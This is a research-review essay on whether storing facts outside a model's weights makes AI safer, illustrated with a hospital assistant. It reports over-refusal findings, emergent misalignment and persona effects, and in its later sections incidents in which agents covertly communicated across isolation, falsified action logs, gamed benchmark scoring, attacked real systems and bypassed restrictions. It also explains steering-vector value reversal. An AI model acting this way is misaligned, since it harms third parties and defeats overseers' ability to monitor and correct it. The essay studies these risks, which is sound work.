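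Safety training can also make a model too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how harmful text in the context leads a model to refuse a harmless question. This would be a serious fault in the hospital, where the table is full of dangerous combinations and the worried daughter needs to hear about them. The *SafeSearch* model also learned to search less when a request looked harmful. On the first set of requests, it searched for 21.8% of its answers, down from 72.8%. A model with plenty of facts in its weights can still give useful safety advice without searching, but a core that relies on its store could offer much less.

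None of these training methods addresses whether refusals still hold after the documents in the store are replaced. *SafeSearch* used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia for training and testing, so its results don't show whether the refusals would hold with different documents. If the hospital trained its assistant's refusals with the March table connected, it would have to rerun the refusal tests when the April table arrived.

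## Can harmless facts change what a model values?

Refusal tests show only whether a model turns down requests it should refuse. New facts could also change how it answers innocent questions, making it careless about money, for example, or contemptuous of the people it talks to. Researchers have caused changes like these with facts that each look harmless on their own. How easily this happens depends on whether they train the facts into the weights or put them in the context.

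### Old bird names and a dictator's favourite composer

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 short exchanges in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant replies with a 19th-century name that is no longer used. After three passes through this data, the model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, its answers gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention.

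Other small datasets had similar effects. Training on the German names of cities that are now in Poland or the Czech Republic made the model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. When the researchers trained it to name only Israeli dishes, it also began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

The experiment most relevant to values trained a model on 90 questions and answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for favourite music. Each answer is harmless and could fit many other people. The model still took on Hitler's persona (the character a model acts out, with its typical opinions and manner) and became broadly misaligned. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated this training in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization* and asked the model for its name, birthplace, parents and year of birth. Its answers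 matched Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five.

Betley and colleagues explain such results by comparing the personas that could have produced the training answers. In Bayesian terms,

P(persona | answers) ∝ P(answers | persona) × P(persona)

The first term on the right is how well a persona predicts the answers, and the second is how readily the model adopts that persona to begin with. A modern assistant would almost never give only archaic bird names, so the first term is tiny for that persona and much larger for a 19th-century speaker. An assistant that is modern about everything except birds would fit the answers as well as the 19th-century speaker does. But GPT-4.1's training data includes many 19th-century authors and probably nobody who writes like one only about birds, so the second term favours the 19th-century speaker. The researchers offer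 this explanation after the fact and can't yet predict what a new dataset will do.

A hospital could cause this by accident. If it fine-tuned its assistant on pharmacy records from the 1990s, the assistant might learn old drug names and also start recommending what doctors recommended then. Checking each record would not reveal the problem, because every record is accurate.

A normal monthly update would be much more varied than a list of bird names, which probably makes it safer. The LessWrong post *narrow finetuning is different* argues that results from such narrow datasets may not carry over to realistic training. Its authors had trained models to believe a false fact, and the models mentioned it even before anyone asked about it. Mixing in generic text made the fact less prominent, though the models still believed it.

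In a closely related effect called emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Research on this effect gives developers some further ways to limit the damage. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that the effect appears after the model has nearly finished learning the task. Stopping early avoided it and kept 93% of the model's performance on average. With medical training data, however, early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that the more strongly a model picks up a behaviour in the subject it trains on, the more the behaviour appears elsewhere. The relationship was much the same for Qwen and Llama models, so a developer could estimate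 the spread in advance.

An external store removes the need for this training. LMLM's database would store "Wagner" in a row under Hitler's name, and the model would not be trained to give it as an answer about itself.

### What a model reads about AI

A pre-training corpus also contains a lot of writing about AI, including news reports, safety research and science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

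For about two thirds of the scenarios, the researchers generated thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. They added documents with good choices to one model's training text and documents with bad choices to another's. The added documents made up about 1% of each model's training text. For a third model, they filtered out most writing about AI. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

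| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model previously trained on text about well-behaved AI.

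This experiment and the one with Hitler's biography both support keeping certain facts out of the weights. A fact in the weights can affect conversations on any subject, and the developer may not notice until much later. If the fact is in the store instead, it has an effect only when the core looks it up. For example, a core could consult stored reports of AI systems deceiving their users to answer a question about AI safety, without having learned from those reports how an AI behaves.

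The table also shows that removing the writing about AI helped much less than adding good examples, so a developer who moved all of that writing to the store and put nothing in its place would miss most of the benefit. The developer would also have to move whole documents, as SILO does with copyrighted books, because the masks in LMLM and Co-LMLM cover only searchable details.

The size of these effects in a commercial assistant is uncertain. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. It is also hard to explain why the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. The researchers suggest that training on more bad behaviour early on may make it easier for post-training to correct.

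### The same facts without any training

Berczi and colleagues put the biographical facts in the context instead, as questions followed by first-person answers, and left the weights alone. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after 15. They describe the process with a sum:

log-odds of the persona = starting point + effect of fine-tuning + effect of the context

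The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model adopts the persona and the probability that it doesn't. If each fact adds a similar amount to the log-odds, the probability of adoption barely changes at first, then rises steeply and levels off near 100%. Llama's answers followed a curve of this shape.

Llama's answers to unrelated questions changed as well. On a scale where 100 is fully aligned, its score fell from about 92 to 53, and with 32 facts it was between 20 and 30. This probably exaggerates how far the change spread, because the score came from only five questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 was more resistant. Its score on the five questions stayed between 70 and 80, even though it claimed to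 be Hitler in up to 90% of its answers.

The other datasets had almost no effect in the context, even with 90 examples.

| Facts | Trained into the weights | Placed in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler's biography | Hitler's persona | Hitler's persona |
| Old bird names | Behaves as if in the 19th century | No shift |
| German names of cities | Behaves as if in Germany in the 1920s–1940s | No shift |
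| Israeli dishes | Pro-Israel political answers | No shift |

Berczi and colleagues think that facts in the context change the persona only if they point to a character the model already knows well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method with 15 other historical personas, and its results fit this explanation. Given 32 facts, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the persona 50% of the time on average. The rate was 80–100% for some of the more famous people and zero for some obscure ones.

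These failures are encouraging for an external store, because most reference facts are more like bird names than like one famous man's biography. A table of drug interactions, for example, doesn't describe a person.

### Learning from bad examples

Context can also make a model misbehave without giving it a famous character to imitate. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, showed models 16 questions with bad answers, then asked them an innocent question on another subject. In one version the bad answers were harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. In another they were false but harmless, such as the claim that London gets more rain than New York. GPT-4o judged whether the models' own answers were misaligned. The table shows the results for six of the models.

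| Model | After harmful advice | After harmless falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

Without any examples, the models gave no misaligned answers except one borderline reply about keeping a neighbour off a lawn. Two harmless falsehoods were sometimes enough to produce a misaligned answer. After reading that red makes bulls angry and that people use only a small percentage of their brains, Gemini 3 Pro advised someone who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino.

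An earlier test found no such effect in GPT-4o, even with 256 examples, all of them insecure code. Afonin and colleagues also found no effect when they tried insecure code on four models, though the models sometimes answered ordinary questions with more code. The choice of examples therefore probably explains the earlier result, although Afonin and colleagues did not test GPT-4o with their other sets of examples.

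Most of the effect disappeared when some of the examples were true. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 24.2% when all 16 answers were false to 7.9% when 12 were false and 1.6% when four were. A reference store with a few mistakes is therefore unlikely to cause much of this effect.

About two thirds of the written reasoning behind misaligned answers mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one case, a good swimmer with no scuba training planned to dive alone in the sea. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a safety warning would break the pattern of incorrect answers, then replied, "Nothing bad will happen." Adding "Prioritize Safety" to the prompt cut Gemini's rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 1.2%. An instruction to prioritise the context instead raised the rate to 41.2%, though the same instruction did not change Grok 4's rate.

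### Examples to follow and documents to consult

If models misbehave because they are continuing a pattern, the same text should do less damage when they have no pattern to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, changing only how they presented eight pieces of harmful advice. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers after reading bad financial advice.

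| How the advice appears in the context | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| As earlier questions and answers, with a new question to complete | About 30% |
| As documents to consult | Under 1% |
| As a log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| As the same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| As documents, with a request to continue in that style | 68.0% |

This result bears directly on external stores, which normally supply documents to consult. The same bad advice that made Gemini reckless as an example did almost nothing as a reference. (The previous section showed that relevant documents can weaken refusals, but in those experiments the user was asking for something harmful.)

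The difference between examples and documents was smaller in Grok 4.1, at about 11 percentage points for the financial advice, and several other recent models showed none. So an operator who replaces the core can't assume the new one will react the same way.

Some hospitals might accidentally create the dangerous version. A hospital could put last year's best replies to patients in the store and prompt the assistant to match their tone. If some of those replies contained bad advice, the assistant might copy their carelessness too. It would be safer to keep sample replies out of the store and describe the tone in the instructions.

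### Memories of the user

Many assistants also store notes about their users and load them into later conversations. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when these notes are irrelevant to the task. In one of their 105 scenarios, the notes mention that a user skims novels quickly, and the user then asks the assistant to merge a large product catalogue. The assistant should use the "comprehensive" setting to check the data, but it may choose "quick".

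For each scenario the researchers listed the settings that mattered and defined

degradation rate = settings that moved to a worse value / settings that mattered

The baseline for each result was the settings the model chose without any notes. Notes that revealed an irrelevant preference, such as impatience or thrift, produced degradation rates of 0.38 to 0.83 across the eight models tested. Neutral notes of the same length and style, which contained ordinary personal facts, produced rates of only 0.05 to 0.12, so the preferences caused most of the degradation.

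These rates are for a worst case, because a program rewrote each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible. They don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. Some of the notes also shared words with the settings. When the researchers swapped in notes from other scenarios to remove this overlap, the effect fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

This could still do a lot of harm in a hospital, where an assistant might skip a second check on a prescription if its notes record that a pharmacist hates queues and takes risks on holiday. In a test with a copy of a real tool, notes about a relaxed attitude to risk led a model to make public a software project that contained code covered by US health privacy law.

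Software that stores memories can make this worse by dropping details. "She books the cheapest flights" may become "prefers the cheapest option", which reads like an instruction for every task. Prompting GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral notes. A relevance filter removed every misleading note in this benchmark. On harder cases, where personal details sometimes mattered, it kept only 61% of the useful notes.

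Reading long texts can also shift a model's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models answer survey questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by political writers. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models did their own research on the same topics, these figures fell to 10.8% and 1.7%, but the actions they chose in related tasks changed about as often as they had after the assigned reading. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The assigned reading was also largely political argument, and a store of facts would contain much less of that.

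### Changed values or a temporary act?

None of the in-context experiments changed the weights, so they did not cause lasting value drift. But the effect can last as long as the software keeps loading the same material. An assistant that writes its own notes could also record a conclusion influenced by a bad entry, and that note would remain after someone deleted the entry.

The assistant that chose the quick check may not have changed its values. It may have tried to please the user as usual, but wrongly concluded that the user wanted speed in everything. Consistent with this, Dabas and colleagues found that the notes shifted the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B in the same direction as an explicit order to favour speed or low cost. When they reversed this shift, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

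Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a similar distinction in role-play. They gave models the personas of historical figures such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false, such as that an invisible ether carries light. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity, to estimate whether the model treated these claims as true. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They also told the model that many experts disagreed and counted how often it stood by the claim.

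The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of fine-tuning. The last row concerns a different set of false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable to the other rows.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer programme of character training | 0.12 | 62% |
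| Bad advice that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Instructions and facts in the context also changed what the model said much more than they changed what it seemed to treat as true. This suggests that most personas are an act, while emergent misalignment also changes what the model treats as true. Nobody has run this test on a model trained on Hitler's biography, so it isn't clear which description fits that model.

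But the probe measures beliefs about facts, and a model can know the facts and still act badly. Gemini knew the dive was dangerous when it told the swimmer not to worry. Such an act is easier to reverse than a change in the weights, but it could harm the swimmer just as much.

### Undoing the change

Facts in the weights are harder to remove. Berczi and colleagues tried to bring back the normal assistant by filling the context with answers such as "As an AI, I don't have a physical form." This recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained on the biography for two passes, but only 14% after five. A few such answers could strengthen the persona at first, perhaps because their format resembled the training data.

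More training might work better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse emergent misalignment, even if the data is unrelated to alignment. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such rapid recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. They could reproduce emergent misalignment, but its strength also depended on superficial features of the data. A developer who sees a model recover after a little extra training should therefore test it on different questions before trusting it.

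### How the hospital's table compares

The pharmacy's table differs from the harmful material in these experiments. Its entries are about drugs, not the assistant, and they are mostly true and cover many subjects. The assistant also consults them instead of imitating them. Sturgeon and colleagues ran a control close to this case, using neutral encyclopedia facts in place of a person's biography. In Llama, the neutral facts had less than half the biography's effect on how the model treated outdated beliefs, and in a smaller Qwen model they had no such effect.

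A core like LMLM might react differently from the models in these experiments. It looks facts up in mid-sentence and repeats what comes back, so it might treat an entry less like a document and more like something it has already said. Gemini gave misaligned answers 3.9% of the time when the bad financial advice took the form of a log of an assistant's answers, compared with under 1% when it took the form of documents. Nobody has run such a test on a core like LMLM.

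The hospital could test its own assistant by asking it questions unrelated to medicine, such as how to invest an inheritance or settle an argument with a neighbour. It would ask each question many times in each of three contexts, containing rows from the March table, rows from the April table, or neutral text of the same length. If the answers became more reckless only with the April rows, the pharmacist could remove those rows in batches until she found the ones responsible.

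## Would the split make AI systems safer?

The hospital's assistant could pass tests like these and still harm people in other ways. Passing would mean that its advice follows the table, that it refuses to help the poisoner even with the relevant row in its context, and that the April entries don't make it reckless about money. Separating the core from the store would reduce some of the remaining risks, move one elsewhere and possibly make another worse.

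| Risk | Effect of the split | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users get dangerous facts from an assistant that runs on the operator's computers | Reduces it | Software can control who looks up which entries |
| Someone downloads the core and supplies the dangerous facts | Reduces it only slightly | The core can use any text in its context |
| Someone tampers with the facts | Moves it | Tampering requires access to the store instead of the weights |
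| The core has bad goals | Mostly leaves it alone | The goals are in the weights |
| The core's values are mistaken and nobody corrects them | May increase it | New facts don't change the values |

### Controlling who can look up dangerous facts

A hospital's poisons team needs to know what dose of a common medicine is fatal, but visitors to the hospital's website rarely do. If this information is in the weights of the hospital's AI assistant, the assistant has to judge from the conversation who is asking, and a visitor can lie. If it is in a restricted table instead, ordinary software can check the user's login before running the lookup, so lying to the assistant won't get a visitor access.

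*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests an arrangement like this for dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. A company could give its model access to databases of such knowledge only when the user is trusted. This works only if the core doesn't already contain that knowledge, and most of the paper is about how to produce such a core.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents about potentially dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents. The researchers then tested the models on subjects such as virology techniques, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. When the models couldn't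 compare the answer options side by side, the filtered ones did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens about the missing subjects. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an introduction for people who work in policy, explains that refusal training teaches a model not to use what it knows but leaves the knowledge in the weights.

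An attacker would not need much computing power, since these attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get. The text they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, including the cost of its test questions.

But someone who already has the right document can skip the training and put the document in the model's context. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a research abstract that contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model answered well. A core with an external store needs to be able to answer from documents in its context, so its developers can't train that ability away.

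Another technique, circuit breaking, did stop the models from using the abstracts. It trains the network so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, and no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Circuit breaking would also undermine the plan for trusted users, because a core that can't process harmful text can't use the restricted database for the poisons team.

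O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document with a search tool could read it without the model's help. That is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a project that involves combining a hundred papers and working out why an experiment failed, because much of the help would come from the core's reasoning.

Filtering seems to work better as models grow, at least up to a modest size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, again as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder and left them out of the training objective. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole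 documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which somewhat eases the worry that a bigger core would learn more from whatever the filter missed.

The experiment also shows that trusted users might get worse answers. When asked common health questions, the models trained without medical tokens gave answers that another model rated ten times less correct and four times less coherent than the ordinary model's. A core with so little medical knowledge would need much more than a table of doses to help the poisons team, because it would lack the background that the other core needed to identify the danger in grapefruit juice.

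Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) mentions one that caught 98% of the harmful material, but only 44% of what it removed was harmful. The paper describes an alternative, which is to train the network so that harmful material mostly changes a designated part of the weights, and then delete that part. This can work even if the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples, because some of what the network learns from the others ends up in the same part. An operator could keep that part in a version for trusted users, but nobody could read the facts in it or correct them one by one.

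Access rules work best for facts that few people need. They can't separate the worried daughter from the poisoner, because both are members of the public and need the same entry in the external memory. In such cases, the hospital still depends on the core's refusals.

### Who controls the edits?

Anyone who can write to the store can change what the assistant does, for example by marking a dangerous pair of drugs as safe. Changing a fact in the weights takes access to the model, computing equipment and some expertise, while changing it in the store takes only a login. A pharmacist can therefore correct the table every month, but more people can also make a mistake or abuse their access.

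Many of the people who want to influence the table will have a legitimate reason to be involved, so they won't have to break into anything. A drug company might offer to maintain it for free. The hospital's finance director might want the cheapest antibiotic listed first, while the health ministry might want its own guidelines to override the pharmacist's. If one supplier provides the same table to 500 hospitals, a single edit changes the advice in all of them.

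The hospital can handle changes to the memory much as it handles changes to other important records. One pharmacist proposes a change, another approves it, and the software keeps both names and the previous entry. The split gives more people access, but its advantage here is that restoring an old entry is much easier than repairing altered weights. The hospital's ethics committee or the developer should also have to approve changes to entries that could interfere with the core's values, such as those about the assistant itself.

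The assistant itself probably shouldn't be able to edit the store of facts. Even without that permission, many copies of a core that consult the same store could communicate through it if each lookup leaves a trace that the other copies can see. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. The minimal permission they needed to install software from a shared repository also let them create folders in its cache, and they used these folders to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

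The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. Some managed to run one command while the record showed another. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. An auditor who relies on a log of lookups therefore needs the log to come from software that the core can't alter.

### Would better facts have prevented recent failures?

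The agents' task, from a benchmark called ExploitGym, was to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into the programs. About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that these agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked, and that they recognised the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

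The agents believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up this check. If the agents had been able to look up an accurate description of the scoring, they would have learned that they could pass by submitting the flags they had generated. That would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have made cheating easier.

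Anthropic has tested more directly whether better facts change what a model does. In September 2026 it reported on four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. To find out why the models acted as they did, the researchers restarted them partway through three of the incidents with different evidence in the context.

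One model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An entry in external memory could have had the same effect.

Claude Mythos 5 responded much less to the evidence. It had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public collection of Python packages, and 15 systems had installed the software. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results one at a time without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

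Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. If so, the model's goal affected what it took to be true. This is a problem for the idea that the store supplies the probabilities and the core supplies the values, because a core like this could retrieve a correct entry and explain it away. The model's actions were also consistent with knowing that the internet was real, in which case it already had the relevant fact.

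In October Anthropic reported less serious cases. In most of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. At least one looks like a factual mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server and used it to finish its calculations there. The model was right about the flaw, and a better store of facts might only have helped it find it sooner.

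Anthropic's remedies mostly concern training and security. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic suspects that changes to training explain the improvement, though it never found a single cause of the original problem. In a system with an external store, developers would have to make those changes to the core.

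As hoped in the LessWrong essay, the split could still limit what a core with bad goals can do, because an operator can withhold entries from it. But finding security flaws is a general skill that would stay in the core, and the agents in these incidents learned a great deal by exploring their surroundings.

### The case for binding values to knowledge

If *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) is right, the split is a step in the wrong direction. The paper objects to the usual order of training, in which a model acquires most of its skills in pre-training and its values afterwards. It argues that this makes the values superficial, so that clever prompts or even well-meant fine-tuning can remove them while leaving the skills intact. It proposes teaching values along with everything else from the first token, so that nobody can easily use the knowledge without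 the values.

The researchers would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single narrator. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, the model would read that "I" am reading it today. A lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about caring for the land. The material would become harder over time, starting with simple definitions of honesty and moving on to cases of corruption and then dilemmas in medicine and law. Because every fact would reach the model through the same "I", the researchers hope it would struggle to use its knowledge against its values.

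The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Its argument for binding depends on the claim that a model that loses its values also loses skills. *Alignment Pretraining* found that text about well-behaved AI can have effects that last through post-training, but it did not test that claim.

Binding would also make facts harder to correct. A model might learn about a sleeping pill from a story in which a wise pharmacist gives it to an anxious old man out of kindness. If a trial then finds that the pill causes falls, a developer correcting the fact in the weights has to change a network that learned the fact and the lesson about kindness together, and then test its values again. With an external store, a pharmacist can change one row and see when the core retrieves it.

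Someone who favours binding could reply that the most dangerous things a model can do, such as planning an attack, depend more on skill than on facts. Moving facts to a store leaves those skills in the core, no better protected than before. Aydin and colleagues compare current models to early nuclear reactors, which relied on added safety devices until disasters such as Chernobyl led engineers to look for inherently safe designs. Access rules for a store are also added safety devices. A core that never learned the dangerous facts is closer to an inherently safe design, but only with regard to those facts.

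Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to commit to a set of values before training starts, and that the finished model might not adapt to very different uses. Developers would probably have to use existing models to rewrite the training text, and the new model would learn those models' values along with their knowledge. Any unnoticed faults in the existing models could become more deeply embedded in the new one.

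### Can an attacker reverse good values?

Two of the same researchers, West and Aydin, had already described a danger in values that are easy to isolate. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) argues that the better a model can tell good behaviour from bad, the easier it may be to make the model behave badly.

Just before a model answers a question x, its internal state is a long list of numbers, v(x). The difference between the states that lead to two types of answer, such as neutral and politically slanted ones, is often roughly the same for every question. An attacker who has measured this difference, c, can add it to the state:

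v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + c

In the hospital's assistant, c might be the difference between a careful answer and a reckless one. If training has made the core distinguish the two sharply and consistently, adding c could make it reckless on every subject without affecting its knowledge of medicine. The results would be less predictable in a core that distinguishes them less clearly.

An attacker can also reverse a model's values without access to its internal state. West and Aydin describe someone who asks a well-aligned model to remove the slant from many slanted sentences, then trains a second model to turn the neutral versions back into the slanted ones. The second model can add the slant to anything the first one writes. Binding values to knowledge wouldn't prevent this, because the attack changes only the finished text.

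Moving facts to a store doesn't in itself make a core's values easier to reverse, but it could make reversing them more useful to an attacker. The altered core could still look up accurate and current facts, whereas if a model's values and knowledge were bound together, reversing the values might damage the knowledge too.

The paradox is still mostly a theoretical argument. West and Aydin sketch three attacks but don't measure whether better-aligned models are easier to subvert. Developers can also make a model more careful by subtracting c. Adding c requires access to the model's internal state, which visitors to the hospital's website don't have. The danger is greatest when a developer publishes the core's weights.

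### Values that never change

Keeping values separate from new facts protects bad values as well as good ones. In the mid-twentieth century, many doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. A model with that view trained into its weights might keep it even after its external memory filled up with surveys in which patients say they want to know.

If the core hides diagnoses only to spare patients the harm it expects the truth to cause, the surveys should change its decision. If it hides them because its values rank the doctor's authority above the patient's wishes, the surveys won't change its decision, and it might even use them to predict which patients will ask awkward questions.

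Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can shift them. Societies lose some good values this way, but they also abandon bad ones. An AI system's goals might never change this way if they were completely separate from the rest of its thinking. Its owners could keep the goals in a file with many backup copies and correct any copying errors. The goals could then outlast everyone who chose them, an outcome called value lock-in. Today's networks have no such file, but their owners can copy fixed weights exactly, which has a similar effect as long as they keep using the same core.

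Supporters of the split can reply that fixed values don't have to be permanent. A developer could retrain the core every few years, following public debate, and test it before and after. That seems better than letting its values drift with whatever is in the store. But this works only if the people who control the weights want to change the values. A government that had trained an assistant to defend its rule could keep the old core and update only the facts, and the assistant would go on defending the government with newer information.

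Values bound to knowledge could be even harder to correct. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in the same way whether a thief or the developer does it, so a model that resists one will probably resist the other. This resistance is an advantage if the developer chose good values at the start, but a serious problem otherwise.

### Storing the facts and binding the rest

A developer could try to combine the two approaches by keeping specific facts in a store and binding general knowledge to values in the weights. The developer would first rewrite the training text as Aydin and colleagues propose, then mark the specific facts in it for the store.

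One story might describe a pharmacist who checks a prescription late in the evening, finds that two of the drugs cause bleeding when taken together, and phones the patient. A lookup would supply that specific interaction, and the training objective would leave it out. The model would still learn from the rest of the story that drugs can interact, that a careful pharmacist checks for this, and that a patient's safety is worth a late phone call.

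Some indirect evidence suggests that a core can learn to behave well without specific facts. When some researchers filtered toxic text out of pre-training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to understand harm to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to broad tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, but not to precise scientific knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that their models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. None of these models had an external store or was trained on text rewritten the way Aydin and colleagues propose.

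The facts in the store would have no values attached. If someone copied the poisons team's table, any other model could use it, including one that never refuses, so the hospital would have to protect the table separately. The model's values would be tied only to the general knowledge and skills in its weights, including the ability to find security flaws, an ability the agents misused in the recent incidents.

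To test whether rewriting the training text binds a core's values to its skills, researchers could train one core on the rewritten text and another on the original, with the same facts in the store. They would then fine-tune both until they stopped refusing harmful requests, and test how well each could still reason. If the core trained on the rewritten text lost as little of its other abilities as the ordinary models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned, the rewriting would have failed to bind them.
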